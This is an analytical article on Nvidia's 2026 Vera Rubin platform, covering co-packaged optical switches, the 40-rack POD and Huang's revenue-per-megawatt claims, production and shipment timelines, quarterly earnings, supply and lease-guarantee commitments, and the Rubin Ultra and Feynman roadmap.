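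Nvidia sells two Ethernet switches of this kind. 张's report for a Chinese financial news site, *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*, describes the SN6810, which has one Spectrum-6 chip, and the larger SN6800, which has four chips and 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Fibers inside the SN6800 distribute the lanes among the chips, so a cluster can grow without another layer of switches. Nvidia also offers Spectrum-6 with pluggable transceivers.

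The design makes repairs harder. A technician can replace a pluggable transceiver in minutes, but if an optical part soldered beside the switch chip breaks, the operator may have to replace the whole switch. Moving the lasers outside the chip package reduces this risk because technicians can replace them separately. The other optical parts still have to fail rarely enough that the harder repairs don't matter.

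### From 10x resiliency to 5x uptime

Nvidia worded its claims for co-packaged optics differently over the year:

| Source | Power | Reliability | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| March launch release | Up to 5x "optical power efficiency" | 10x "resiliency" | Pluggable transceivers |
| May release | 5x "power efficiency" | 5x "AI uptime" | Networks with traditional transceivers |
| Summer article on Spectrum-6 | 5x "power efficiency" | 10x mean time between incidents | Not stated |

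Nvidia's technical article on the switches claims ten times the network resiliency and, as a separate measure, five times as long without "link flaps", in which a connection drops and comes back. A link flap can interrupt a training run even if nothing is broken. Nvidia's May release gave only the fivefold figure, which was not a halving of the resiliency claim, and the tenfold figure had returned by summer.

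Such gains matter because large clusters have so many parts. If 50,000 transceivers each fail once every 500 years on average, the cluster loses one about every three and a half days. A tenfold improvement would extend that to more than a month.

The change in wording about power is more misleading. The technical article gives the gain as "5x power reduction per 1.6 Tb/s port", which refers to the optical part of a port. In May, Nvidia (2026) dropped the word "optical" and compared whole networks, which suggests that the network would draw a fifth of the power. Switch chips and network cards also draw power, and new optics do little to reduce it. Shainer's 2025 slides showed a smaller gain, about three times as many GPUs for the same power.

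According to the cloud company Lambda, Nvidia's first co-packaged switch saves 3 kilowatts per rack (TechNews, *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器*, June 2026). If this refers to a rack of Blackwell GPUs, the saving is a little over 2 percent of the rack's power. In a 100-megawatt data center, that would power about 17 more racks.

### What operators have installed

Nvidia said in May that its Ethernet switches with co-packaged optics were in production, and named CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters. In July, the market researcher TrendForce reported that Nvidia had started shipping them to selected partners, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. By August, Nvidia had announced full production. The main suppliers, according to 张, are TSMC for the photonic chips, Lumentum and TFC for laser parts, SPIL for packaging, and Foxconn for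 switch assembly.

TrendForce saw the yield of the optical parts, the capacity for making photonic chips and the capacity for packaging as possible limits on supply. Nvidia writes in its technical article of a "guaranteed 100% yield", meaning that it tests the optical parts first and attaches only those that work. This figure leaves out the parts that fail the test, and the number of failures limits production.

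On November 16, Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with co-packaged switches (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). It is the largest installation made public by November, and the companies call it the first large-scale use of the technology for production AI work. The cluster doesn't use Vera Rubin, and its switches are apparently InfiniBand rather than Ethernet, since each has 144 ports, like Nvidia's InfiniBand model, while the Ethernet models have 128 or 512. It shows that co-packaged optics can run outside a laboratory at this scale. Lambda and Nvidia describe lower power use and longer times between interruptions, but both have an interest in the result, and the cluster is too new to show how the optics hold up over years.

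In the summer, Nvidia named CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla as early Spectrum-6 customers. In the November MLPerf results, training scaled almost perfectly to 1,024 Rubin GPUs, so the links between racks can't have slowed it much. But those GPUs fill only about 15 racks, and Nvidia claims 95 percent network efficiency for clusters a hundred times as large.

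## The 40-rack POD and Nvidia's revenue arithmetic

Nvidia says its 40-rack POD delivers 60 exaflops, or 60 quintillion operations per second, though that number depends on the number format used. At GTC, Jensen Huang argued that a data center with Vera Rubin could earn five times as much per megawatt as one with Blackwell, and Nvidia says the figure could be up to ten times with Groq chips added. Both revenue estimates depend on how many customers will pay for speed.

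### What the 40 racks hold

Nvidia's article on the POD gives totals but no count for each kind of rack. The 1,152 Rubin GPUs fill 16 NVL72 racks. The number of LPX racks can be estimated from the total bandwidth between chips in the same rack or linked group, which Nvidia puts at 10 petabytes per second. NVLink in the 16 GPU racks supplies 4.2 petabytes per second. Nine LPX racks would bring the total to 9.9, and ten to 10.6. That would leave 14 or 15 of the 40 racks for CPUs, storage and switches.

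| Rack | Number | Processors | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16 | 1,152 GPUs, 576 CPUs | 331 TB of HBM, 864 TB of CPU memory | 3.0 to 3.7 MW |
| Groq 3 LPX | 9 or 10 (estimate) | 2,304 or 2,560 LPUs | 1.2 or 1.3 TB of SRAM, up to 120 TB of DDR5 | 0.9 or 1.0 MW |
| Vera CPU, STX and SPX | 14 or 15 together (estimate) | 256 CPUs in each CPU rack | 384 TB in each CPU rack | 115 kW for the CPUs in each CPU rack |

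The power figures are also estimates. The trade site Hashrate Index puts an NVL72 rack at about 190 kilowatts in its efficient Max-Q setting and 230 in its full-power Max-P setting. Hadidi's estimate for a tray of eight LPUs works out to 96 kilowatts per LPX rack. If none of the remaining racks draws more than a CPU rack, the POD needs between 4 and 6 megawatts.

Nine or ten LPX racks can hold Kimi K2's feed-forward weights at one byte per weight, but not those of the 2-trillion-weight model in Nvidia's projections, which needs about 16 racks. To run that model the way Nvidia describes, an operator would have to combine the LPX racks of two PODs or store the weights in fewer bits.

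### Sixty exaflops in four bits

Nearly all of the 60 exaflops come from the GPUs. In its June datasheet, Nvidia lists 3.6 exaflops per NVL72 rack for inference in NVFP4, its 4-bit format, so 16 racks reach 57.6. Nine LPX racks add 2.8, for a total of 60.4. This total mixes two formats, because Nvidia's LPU figure is for 8-bit numbers. The GPU figure also assumes sparsity.

With other formats, the same POD has these peak speeds:

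| Arithmetic | 16 NVL72 racks | 9 LPX racks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit sparse on GPUs, 8-bit on LPUs | 57.6 exaflops | 2.8 | 60.4 |
| 4-bit dense on GPUs, 8-bit on LPUs | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.1 |
| 8-bit dense on both | 20.2 | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| 64-bit, emulated on GPUs | 0.23 | none | 0.23 |
| 64-bit, native on GPUs | 0.038 | none | 0.038 |

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, measures their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number is precise to about 16 decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. Language models can run on numbers this coarse, but in a climate simulation, which builds each time step on the one before, the rounding errors would ruin the result.

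The list also ranks machines by their measured speed on a test problem, whereas 60 exaflops is a theoretical peak. In 2022, the American supercomputer Frontier became the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop. Its speed was almost 30 times the POD's native 64-bit peak. Rubin can reach six times its native speed by combining many low-precision multiplications into 64-bit results, but Nvidia lists that speed only for matrix multiplication.

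### Why Huang counts tokens per megawatt

Nvidia calls a data center whose product is tokens an "AI factory". Huang's argument for buying the newest hardware starts from the factory's power supply. A one-gigawatt site cannot grow into a two-gigawatt site, he said, so its owner can earn more only by getting more tokens from each watt or charging more for each token. As a formula, revenue is

$$R = P \cdot t \cdot \sum_i s_i \cdot T_i \cdot c_i$$

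where *P* is the power in megawatts and *t* the operating time in seconds. For each price tier *i*, *s* is the share of power that the operator gives it, *T* the tokens per second from each megawatt, and *c* the price per token.

Huang added that a gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years even with nothing in it. With the wrong chips, he said, "even if it's free, it's not cheap enough". In terms of cost per token, this is true only of very inefficient chips. The empty site costs $2.7 billion a year, and electricity adds about $0.9 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour. A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs costs about $12.5 billion a year in total, according to the hourly estimate by Ibarra and colleagues and the 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt that Nvidia's product page implies. Free chips would therefore produce cheaper tokens than Rubin if their output per watt were above about 28 percent of Rubin's.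 Their owner would still sell fewer tokens, which is Huang's main point.

### Five price tiers

On its product page, Nvidia assigns a model and a text length to each price:

| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model | Text already in the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 32,000 tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 |
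| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 |

Only the step from $45 to $150 is for speed alone, since the step from $6 to $45 also pays for longer texts.

These are Nvidia's assumptions about future prices. In the keynote, Huang presented the $150 tier as something that might exist "one day", and defended the price with the example of a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day. Those tokens would cost $7,500 a day, or about $1.9 million over 250 working days. Huang said a research team would hardly notice the cost, which may be true of a team with a large budget, but few employers would spend that much on each researcher.

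The $45 price is easier to justify. In the trace by Zhu and colleagues, an average request to a coding agent produced about 4,600 tokens. At $45 per million tokens and 400 tokens per second, that answer costs 18 cents more than at $6 and 40 tokens per second, and arrives 1.7 minutes sooner. The developer pays about $6 per hour of waiting saved, which is cheap if they would otherwise sit and wait, but poor value if they work on something else in the meantime or the agent runs overnight. The estimate excludes any charge for the text that the agent rereads at every call.

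### Rebuilding the 5x and the 10x

In its March article on the LPX, Nvidia claims up to five times the revenue per megawatt for Vera Rubin alone and up to ten times with the LPX. Both figures use the GB200 NVL72 as the baseline, so by these figures adding the LPX only doubles revenue per megawatt. Tom's Hardware gave the baseline for the tenfold figure as "running both phases on GPUs alone", which makes the LPX's contribution look five times as large as Nvidia claims.

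Huang explained the fivefold figure with an example in which the operator gives a quarter of its power to each of the free, medium, high and premium tiers. The $45 tier is therefore the fastest in this calculation, and the $150 tier is excluded. Huang said that Vera Rubin raises throughput tenfold in the most valuable tier, and that adding Groq chips raises it 35-fold.

These numbers are enough to rebuild the calculation, if the LPX racks serve only the premium tier. Let *w* be the premium tier's share of the GB200's revenue and *g* the gain in the other paid tiers. Then

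$$10w + g(1-w) = 5$$
$$35w + g(1-w) = 10$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *w* = 0.2 and *g* = 3.75. The premium tier therefore brings in 20 percent of the revenue on the GB200, 40 percent on Vera Rubin and 70 percent with the LPX.

Lockwood's *GTC 2026 recap* (2026) puts the yearly revenue on Huang's chart at $30 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $150 billion for Vera Rubin. On that scale, adding the LPX would raise the Vera Rubin figure to $300 billion. The table shows how revenue changes if the premium price is lower, or if fewer customers want speed and the operator moves power from the premium tier to the medium and high tiers. The free tier keeps its quarter of the power in every case.

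| Premium price | Power for the premium tier | GB200 | Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin with LPX | Gain from the LPX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 25% | $30 billion | $150 billion (5x) | $300 billion (10x) | 2x |
| $45 | 10% | $34 billion | $141 billion (4.2x) | $201 billion (6x) | 1.4x |
| $15 | 25% | $26 billion | $110 billion (4.2x) | $160 billion (6.2x) | 1.5x |
| $15 | 10% | $32 billion | $125 billion (3.9x) | $145 billion (4.5x) | 1.2x |
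| No premium tier | 0% | $36 billion | $135 billion (3.8x) | not needed | none |

The GB200's revenue is highest in the last row. Its owner would earn more by selling no premium tokens, so Huang's equal split puts the older rack at a disadvantage. Vera Rubin keeps its advantage in every row because it also gains in the cheaper tiers. If output in those tiers only doubled, as Ibarra and colleagues found for DeepSeek R1 compared with a GB300 running current software, the fivefold figure would fall to 3.6.

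The LPX's contribution is much less certain. In the bandwidth calculation for the 35x claim, adding the LPX gave a gain of only 40 percent over Rubin alone at 400 tokens per second, before counting the LPX racks' power. If that figure replaced Huang's 3.5-fold gain, the first row would end at $174 billion, or 5.8 times the GB200's revenue.

### Who would buy all the tokens?

In the first row of the table, the operator with LPX racks sells 3.5 times as many premium tokens as the operator with Vera Rubin alone, and still charges $45. If customers instead want only as many premium tokens as Vera Rubin alone could supply, the operator with LPX racks needs 7 percent of its power for them instead of 25, and can use the rest for the medium and high tiers. Revenue then rises by about a fifth, from $150 billion to $182 billion.

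GPUs can move between tiers as demand changes, but LPX racks are much less useful in the cheap tiers. Lockwood also expects the best ratio of LPUs to GPUs to shift whenever models change, leaving operators with too many LPX racks or too few. MoE models already leave many LPUs idle. Lockwood thinks this matters little because the chips have no expensive HBM and idle racks draw little power.

The projected output is very large compared with current use, though cheaper tokens may increase demand. Huang said that a one-gigawatt factory would go from producing 2 million tokens per second to 700 million within two years, or 22 quadrillion a year at full use. Nvidia's POD article puts world consumption at more than 10 quadrillion tokens a year, which may include tokens that models read as well as those they generate. One such factory could therefore produce about twice as many tokens as the world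 was using, and Huang said Nvidia's suppliers could equip several gigawatts a month.

Prices would probably fall with so much new supply. At $150 billion a year, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would earn 12 times what it costs to own and run, which would attract competitors with the same hardware. Nvidia also promises tokens at a tenth of the cost. If operators pass that saving on, their customers gain and revenue per megawatt rises much less. According to a report on his meetings with analysts during GTC week, Huang said he wished OpenAI and Anthropic were public companies because their accounts could prove the link between tokens and revenue.

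The projected throughput is also optimistic. In the rebuilt calculation, Vera Rubin alone produces premium tokens for about $2.35 per million, based on the $12.5 billion yearly cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimated $4.18 in July for DeepSeek R1 at 350 tokens per second, even though that model is a third of the size and had only 8,000 tokens of input. Better software may close the gap, but the $45 price would leave a large margin even at several times the projected cost.

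### Costs, empty hours and aging chips

Lockwood objects that revenue per gigawatt ignores the cost of the equipment, and suspects that Nvidia might charge nearly five times as much per watt for Rubin as for Blackwell. By the later estimates of Ibarra and colleagues, a gigawatt of GB200 racks at 130 kilowatts each costs about $9 billion a year, so Rubin costs only roughly 40 percent more per watt. Lockwood's figure of $10 billion to build a gigawatt Blackwell site, extrapolated from a Microsoft data center, looks too low, since the site would cost nearly that much every year.

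Two of Lockwood's other objections are stronger. Huang assumes that every GPU is busy all year, which no operator manages, and he leaves out later years. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time drops by 70 to 80 percent in two years. If revenue fell at that rate, it would halve every year, and the total over five years would be less than twice the first year's revenue. Huang pointed out that cloud prices for Nvidia's six-year-old Ampere GPUs were rising. This may reflect the shortage of GPUs in early 2026, and an owner who counts on rising prices is assuming that the shortage will last.

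Lockwood agrees that Rubin is better value than Blackwell and that power is the right thing to measure, but he doesn't believe that anyone will make $150 billion a year from a gigawatt.

### DSX and the search for spare power

If power limits revenue, an operator can also earn more by wasting less power. Nvidia's DSX platform combines a reference design for data centers with software for planning and running them. One part, DSX Air, simulates a site before the hardware arrives. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) names CoreWeave, Siam.AI and Hydra Host as users. Huang said there was "a factor of two" to gain from DSX, but in its launch release Nvidia claimed more narrowly that DSX Max-Q would fit 30 percent more AI equipment into a fixed power supply and that DSX Flex would unlock 100 gigawatts of "stranded" grid power.

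Operators usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its peak, although the racks rarely all peak at once. With Max-Q, they reserve less per rack, and the software moves power to the racks that need it. By Hashrate Index's figures, 100 megawatts would supply 434 NVL72 racks at 230 kilowatts each, or 21 percent more (526) at 190 kilowatts.

The rest may come from cooling. Nvidia's POD article gives the 30 percent figure for a system cooled with water at 45°C, and says that using water this warm saves enough power for up to 10 percent more racks than using water at 35°C. Gains of 21 and 10 percent compound to about 33 percent. If so, a data center that already uses warm water would gain only about a fifth from the software.

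Token output also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of racks. If all 526 racks needed full power at the same time, they would draw 121 megawatts, and the software would have to slow some down. The gain is largest when training, inference and other work peak at different times, and smallest when one heavy workload fills the whole site.

DSX Flex manages a data center's demand on the power grid. Utilities build their grids for a few hours of very high demand, so much of the capacity lies unused the rest of the year. A data center that can cut its consumption during those hours could connect without waiting for new power plants or lines. Software from a partner, Emerald AI, reads signals from the grid and adjusts the data center's power. The capacitors in the NVL72 can't do this because they hold only 400 joules per GPU, enough to run one for about a fifth of a second.

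Nvidia didn't say in the release which grids the 100 gigawatts refer to or how often data centers would have to cut back, so the number is best read as an estimate of what the grid could offer if operators and utilities agreed to cutbacks. The lost output could be small. A site that halved its power for 100 hours a year would lose about 0.6 percent of its annual output, far less than it would lose by waiting a year for a grid connection.

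## From "full production" in March to shipments in November

Nvidia's phrase "full production" can refer to a point many months before a Vera Rubin rack runs customers' models and starts earning money for its operator. TSMC needs months to turn a silicon wafer into finished Rubin dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies beside stacks of HBM. Server makers such as Dell and Foxconn build the packaged chips into trays and racks, test them and ship them. At the data center, the buyer connects power, cooling water and the network, then tests everything again before letting customers use the racks.

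Public statements and tests show how far the two main racks had come:

| Stage | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Factories make the chips | January: Nvidia says Rubin is in full production | March: Nvidia says the same of all seven chips, including the LPU |
| Companies build the racks | May: Nvidia says server makers are building systems "at scale" | August: Nvidia says the LPX is in full production |
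| A rack runs an outside test | July: CoreWeave tests a pre-production rack | August: Artificial Analysis tests a pre-release service in Nvidia's data center |
| Racks ship to buyers | Between late July and October 25 | Nvidia gave no date in August |
| Cloud customers can rent them | By November 17, at Oracle and Google | Nebius and Groq announced plans in August |

### One phrase for several stages

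In its January 5 launch release, Nvidia said Rubin was in full production and that partners would offer products in the second half of the year. In March, it said the seven chips were in full production, with the racks still due in the second half. But on May 31, Nvidia said the platform was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would begin in the fall. In late August, Huang said in Nvidia's July-quarter results that Vera Rubin was "now in full production". On November 17, Nvidia said the NVL72 "has shipped".

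The March and May statements are compatible because the March one is about chips and the May one is about the platform built from them. Factories can produce chips in volume while server makers are only starting on the racks. The January statement is harder to reconcile with the May one. A product already in full production in January can't still be ramping up to it at the end of May, so the January statement holds only if "Rubin" meant the chips. The May release is also inconsistent with itself, because it describes the platform as still ramping up and, a few paragraphs later, describes server makers and storage companies as "in full-scale production".

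Nvidia's March statement about the LPX covered the chip, and its August statement covered the rack. Nvidia doubled the size of the LPX's trays between the two statements, so the rack in its final form can't have been in full production in March.

Nvidia did not break a delivery promise. It first said the second half of the year, then the fall, and the NVL72 shipped in the quarter that ended on October 25. The system may even have shipped early. Nvidia reported almost $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue for that quarter, all of which would have had to come in less than eight weeks if shipments began no earlier than September 1. Either shipments started in August, or some of the revenue came from parts that server makers had not yet built into finished racks. Nvidia sells much of its hardware to server makers, so it can book a sale well before a cloud provider has a working machine.

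The specifications changed more than the dates. By November, Nvidia had lowered its figures for memory bandwidth by 13 percent and for NVLink by about 17 percent. The lower memory figure is consistent with, but doesn't prove, a decision to ship Rubin with slower HBM4 memory instead of waiting for suppliers to reach the planned speed.

### Almost $20 billion in the first volume quarter

Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, according to Nvidia, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Later that month, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

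Kress presented the results on November 17. The analysts' estimates in the table come from *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

| | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Analysts' estimate for October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion | $109.1 billion |
| Data center revenue | about $89 billion | $107.6 billion | $101.9 billion |
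| Net income | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion | – |
| Gross margin | 75.0% | 74.8% | – |

On Nvidia's earnings call, Kress put Vera Rubin's revenue at nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments and called the ramp the fastest in the company's history, according to Eastmoney's Chinese translation of the call, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

The $20 billion is a little under a fifth of data center revenue and slightly more than the whole increase since the previous quarter, about $19 billion. Revenue from everything else Nvidia sells to data centers, mainly Blackwell, was therefore flat or slightly down. Some buyers probably took Rubin racks instead of Blackwell ones, so the $20 billion isn't all additional business.

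Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia gave neither the number of systems shipped nor their average price. Assuming a rack sells for $5 million to $8 million, $20 billion would buy 2,500 to 4,000 racks with 180,000 to 288,000 GPUs. At the 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt implied by Nvidia's product page, they would fill 0.45 to 0.72 gigawatts of data centers. In March, Huang had said that Nvidia's suppliers could equip several gigawatts a month. Sales were still far below that rate in October, though a product's first quarter is always slow.

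For the quarter that ends in January, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, with no sales of data center processors to China. That quarter has an extra week, according to TechPowerUp's reprint of the release, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, so revenue would rise 12 percent in total but only about 4 percent per week.

Nvidia also expected its gross margin to drop to between 71 and 72 percent. Kress called this the low point and forecast 72 to 73 percent for the following fiscal year. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for that year. If Nvidia charges more for its racks, buyers will save less per token than promised.

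### Which clouds have racks running

In November, Nvidia said its partners CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius had NVL72 racks running. It expected SpaceXSI, apparently the company it had called SpaceXAI in May, to follow soon.

A running rack may still be in testing or reserved for one customer. General availability is a stricter test, because it means any customer of the cloud can order the service. Nvidia reported it for two of the five: Oracle's NVL72 systems and Google's A5X instances, which are virtual machines that use Vera Rubin. Nvidia did not list Amazon's AWS, the largest cloud company, among the clouds with running racks, although it named AWS as a user of Vera CPUs. The list began with "including", so AWS could have had racks too.

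Large cloud companies took about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half as long as Grace Blackwell took, according to Kerravala's (2026) account of the call, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. A faster start is plausible because the new rack keeps the old one's basic layout and has no internal cables or hoses.

The big AI developers are among the customers who rent the racks from these clouds. Nvidia said it had expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin through cloud providers. Meta planned to deploy more Vera Rubin hardware itself. Kress expected the leading AI labs to account for about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026. The hyperscalers, which operate the biggest clouds, were the largest group of direct buyers and spent $60 billion in the October quarter. The rest, about $47 billion, came from smaller AI clouds,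 industrial companies and other businesses.

### The LPX has announced customers but no reported sales

When Nvidia put the LPX into full production in August, it named Nebius, an AI cloud company, as the first cloud to adopt it. Nebius planned to offer the LPX through Token Factory, its service that runs open models for developers. The programming interface would stay the same, so developers could switch without rewriting their software. Groq planned to be among the next adopters, which would make it a customer for racks built on its own technology. Nvidia gave no date for either service.

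In the November results, Nvidia lists Nebius both among the companies that run NVL72 racks and among those building with Vera CPUs. The items on shipments and cloud availability at the top of Nvidia's list cover the NVL72 and the Vera CPU but not the LPX. This suggests that the LPX had not reached a milestone that Nvidia wanted to list beside the NVL72's, though there may have been a small installation or a private trial. In March, Huang had expected the LPX to ship in "probably about Q3".

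LPX sales are also hard to find in Nvidia's accounts, which divide data center revenue by type of customer, not type of rack. Nvidia counts the LPX as part of the Vera Rubin platform, so the nearly $20 billion could include some LPX racks, but the figure doesn't show how many.

### What the trillion dollars counted

At GTC, Huang said he saw at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027, twice the $500 billion he had presented at a conference in Washington in October 2025. In Rev's November 2025 transcript, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, Kress defines the earlier figure as the sales Nvidia could foresee from its Blackwell and Rubin generations over 2025 and 2026 together. That total can't have included the LPX, because Nvidia didn't license Groq's technology until December.

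The new $1 trillion figure covers three years instead of two, so average revenue per year rises by a third, from $250 billion to $333 billion. The total includes everything Nvidia had already sold since the start of 2025, so only part of it is new orders.

By November, Nvidia's own forecasts went beyond it. Kress raised expected growth for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from 70 to 75 percent. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so they match calendar years closely enough for a rough sum. The total is too low because the table leaves out the quarter that ended in April 2026.

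| Period | Nvidia's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $216 billion | Reported |
| Late April to October 25, 2026 | $212 billion | Reported |
| Late October 2026 to January 2027 | $130 billion | Forecast |
| Fiscal 2028 | about $600 billion | Forecast, 75% above the two rows before it |
| Total | about $1,160 billion | |

If data centers keep their current 93 percent share, they alone would bring in more than a trillion dollars. But more than half of the total in the table is forecast. The revenue Nvidia has reported is consistent with Huang's projection but doesn't confirm it, because 2027 would have to be by far the largest of the three years for it to hold.

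Kress told analysts that the forecast accounts for whether data centers will be ready, how strong demand is and whether customers can raise the money. Nvidia has taken on large obligations to help secure supply and financing.

### Three years of purchases, ordered in advance

By the end of the October quarter, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity. Everything it sold in that quarter cost about $29 billion to produce. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years, or about two if sales grow as Nvidia forecasts. Kerravala reports that some of the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

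Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, published the day before the results, says Nvidia's purchase commitments are so large that they keep rivals from getting enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. It cites SemiAnalysis's finding that the commitments had risen by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, mostly for memory. It also mentions reports that Huang had begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable.

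Nvidia has an ordinary reason to order early. It could not build as many GPUs as it could sell at the start of 2026, and Kress credited additional supply for part of the higher growth forecast. The orders that secure memory for Rubin also make that memory unavailable for other companies' chips. If demand falls, Nvidia's obligations stay the same, and it would have to pay for parts it can't sell, renegotiate with suppliers or cut prices.

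### Lending its credit to customers

Nvidia also supports the companies that buy its chips. Many are neoclouds, which borrow heavily to buy Nvidia hardware and then rent out the computing power. CoreWeave and Nebius are among the best known.

Nvidia can help a customer with weak credit buy its hardware by guaranteeing the customer's lease. Suppose a new neocloud wants to lease an unbuilt data center. A bank may refuse to lend the landlord money for construction because the neocloud could go bankrupt long before the loan is repaid. If Nvidia promises to pay the rent in that case, a much stronger company backs the lease, so the landlord gets the loan and the neocloud fills the building with Nvidia's racks. Nvidia records the sale when it delivers the hardware and pays on the guarantee only if the neocloud fails.

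The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls the company "something of a central bank" for these customers. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) breaks down the total, which runs to the July quarter and also covers other large customers. Up to $164.5 billion is guarantees and other commitments, including promises to buy computing capacity, and more than $7 billion is direct investment in AI clouds. On the November call, Nvidia put its guarantees alone at $118 billion. The details were not available that day because Nvidia postponed its formal quarterly report to "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Nvidia normally files the report with its results.

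Nvidia's largest single guarantee is for OpenAI. In August, Nvidia announced that it would back the PORTS-Pike campus, a data center under construction in Ohio, with $105 billion. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment there. Kress said in November that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia therefore won't have to pay for a campus that never gets started, but it is still exposed if OpenAI finishes the campus and later can't pay for it, which is the risk the lenders want covered.

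Critics call such arrangements circular, because Nvidia's money or credit helps pay for Nvidia's chips and the sales then look like independent demand. Huang called the criticism "ridiculous". The concern reached the credit market in July. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, reports that the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose to 0.82 percent of the insured amount. This was a record for Nvidia but still low, implying a default risk of between 1 and 2 percent a year if lenders recovered 40 percent of their money.

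Nvidia's best defense is that its chips are in use. Kress said every cloud Nvidia supplies was using all of its Nvidia capacity. Some customers renewed their contracts for the older Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and the rent for a B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. Idle chips bought only because of cheap financing would have pushed rents down. Hyperscalers, which can mostly pay for their own hardware, accounted for 56 percent of data center revenue, so most of it didn't come from neoclouds. Kress added that all customers pay the same prices and that Nvidia first considers whether their sites and funding are ready when it allocates hardware.

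Firmus, an Australian neocloud, wanted to raise up to $5.5 billion on the stock market in October, at a valuation of about $30 billion, but withdrew the offering when it could not attract enough international investors. The Information then reported that Nvidia, already a shareholder, was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

Nobody can tell from high rents in 2026 what a data center will earn in 2030, when many of the leases and loans will still be running. If demand for computing dropped, neoclouds would default just as Nvidia's sales fell and its suppliers still expected payment for the parts it had ordered. By Shilov's count, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, more than a year of revenue even at the level forecast for the January quarter.

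## The roadmap after Rubin: Rosa, Feynman and optical NVLink

Vera Rubin is the first of three yearly platforms on the roadmap that Jensen Huang showed at GTC 2026. Nvidia planned to follow it with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new GPU design, Feynman, in 2028. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that the main new rack for 2027 had been delayed to 2028. In November, Colette Kress, by then also interim chief executive, still called the roadmap "on track".

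### The plan by year

| Part | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
| CPU | Vera | Vera | Rosa |
| LPU | LP30 (Groq 3) | LP35 | LP40 |
| NVLink | NVLink 6 | NVLink 7 | NVLink 8, partly optical |
| Data processor | BlueField-4 | No new version | BlueField-5 |
| Network card | ConnectX-9 | No new version | ConnectX-10 |
| Ethernet switch | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-7 |
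| Most GPUs in one NVLink group | 72 | 576 | 1,152 |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes Rubin Ultra as a package of four compute dies, twice as many as Rubin, with a terabyte of HBM. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) adds a memory bandwidth of 32 terabytes per second and a 4-bit speed of 100 petaflops. That speed is double the 50 petaflops Nvidia gives for Rubin, so it is presumably a sparse figure too. The Next Platform expected the NVLink speed to double, but Patel and colleagues put it at 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction, the same as Nvidia's March figure for Rubin.

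The NVL72 uses a rack design called Oberon. For Rubin Ultra, Nvidia also designed Kyber, a rack with 36 vertical blades that each hold four GPUs and two Vera CPUs, for a total of 144 GPUs.

For Feynman, Nvidia promised stacked dies and custom HBM but did not say what it would stack or give the speed, memory size or power draw. Putting cache on top of the processor would free space for more arithmetic units, and The Next Platform considers this the easier option. Jon Peddie Research names TSMC's 1.6-nanometer A16 process, but *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in July that Intel was about to win some of the wafer and packaging work.

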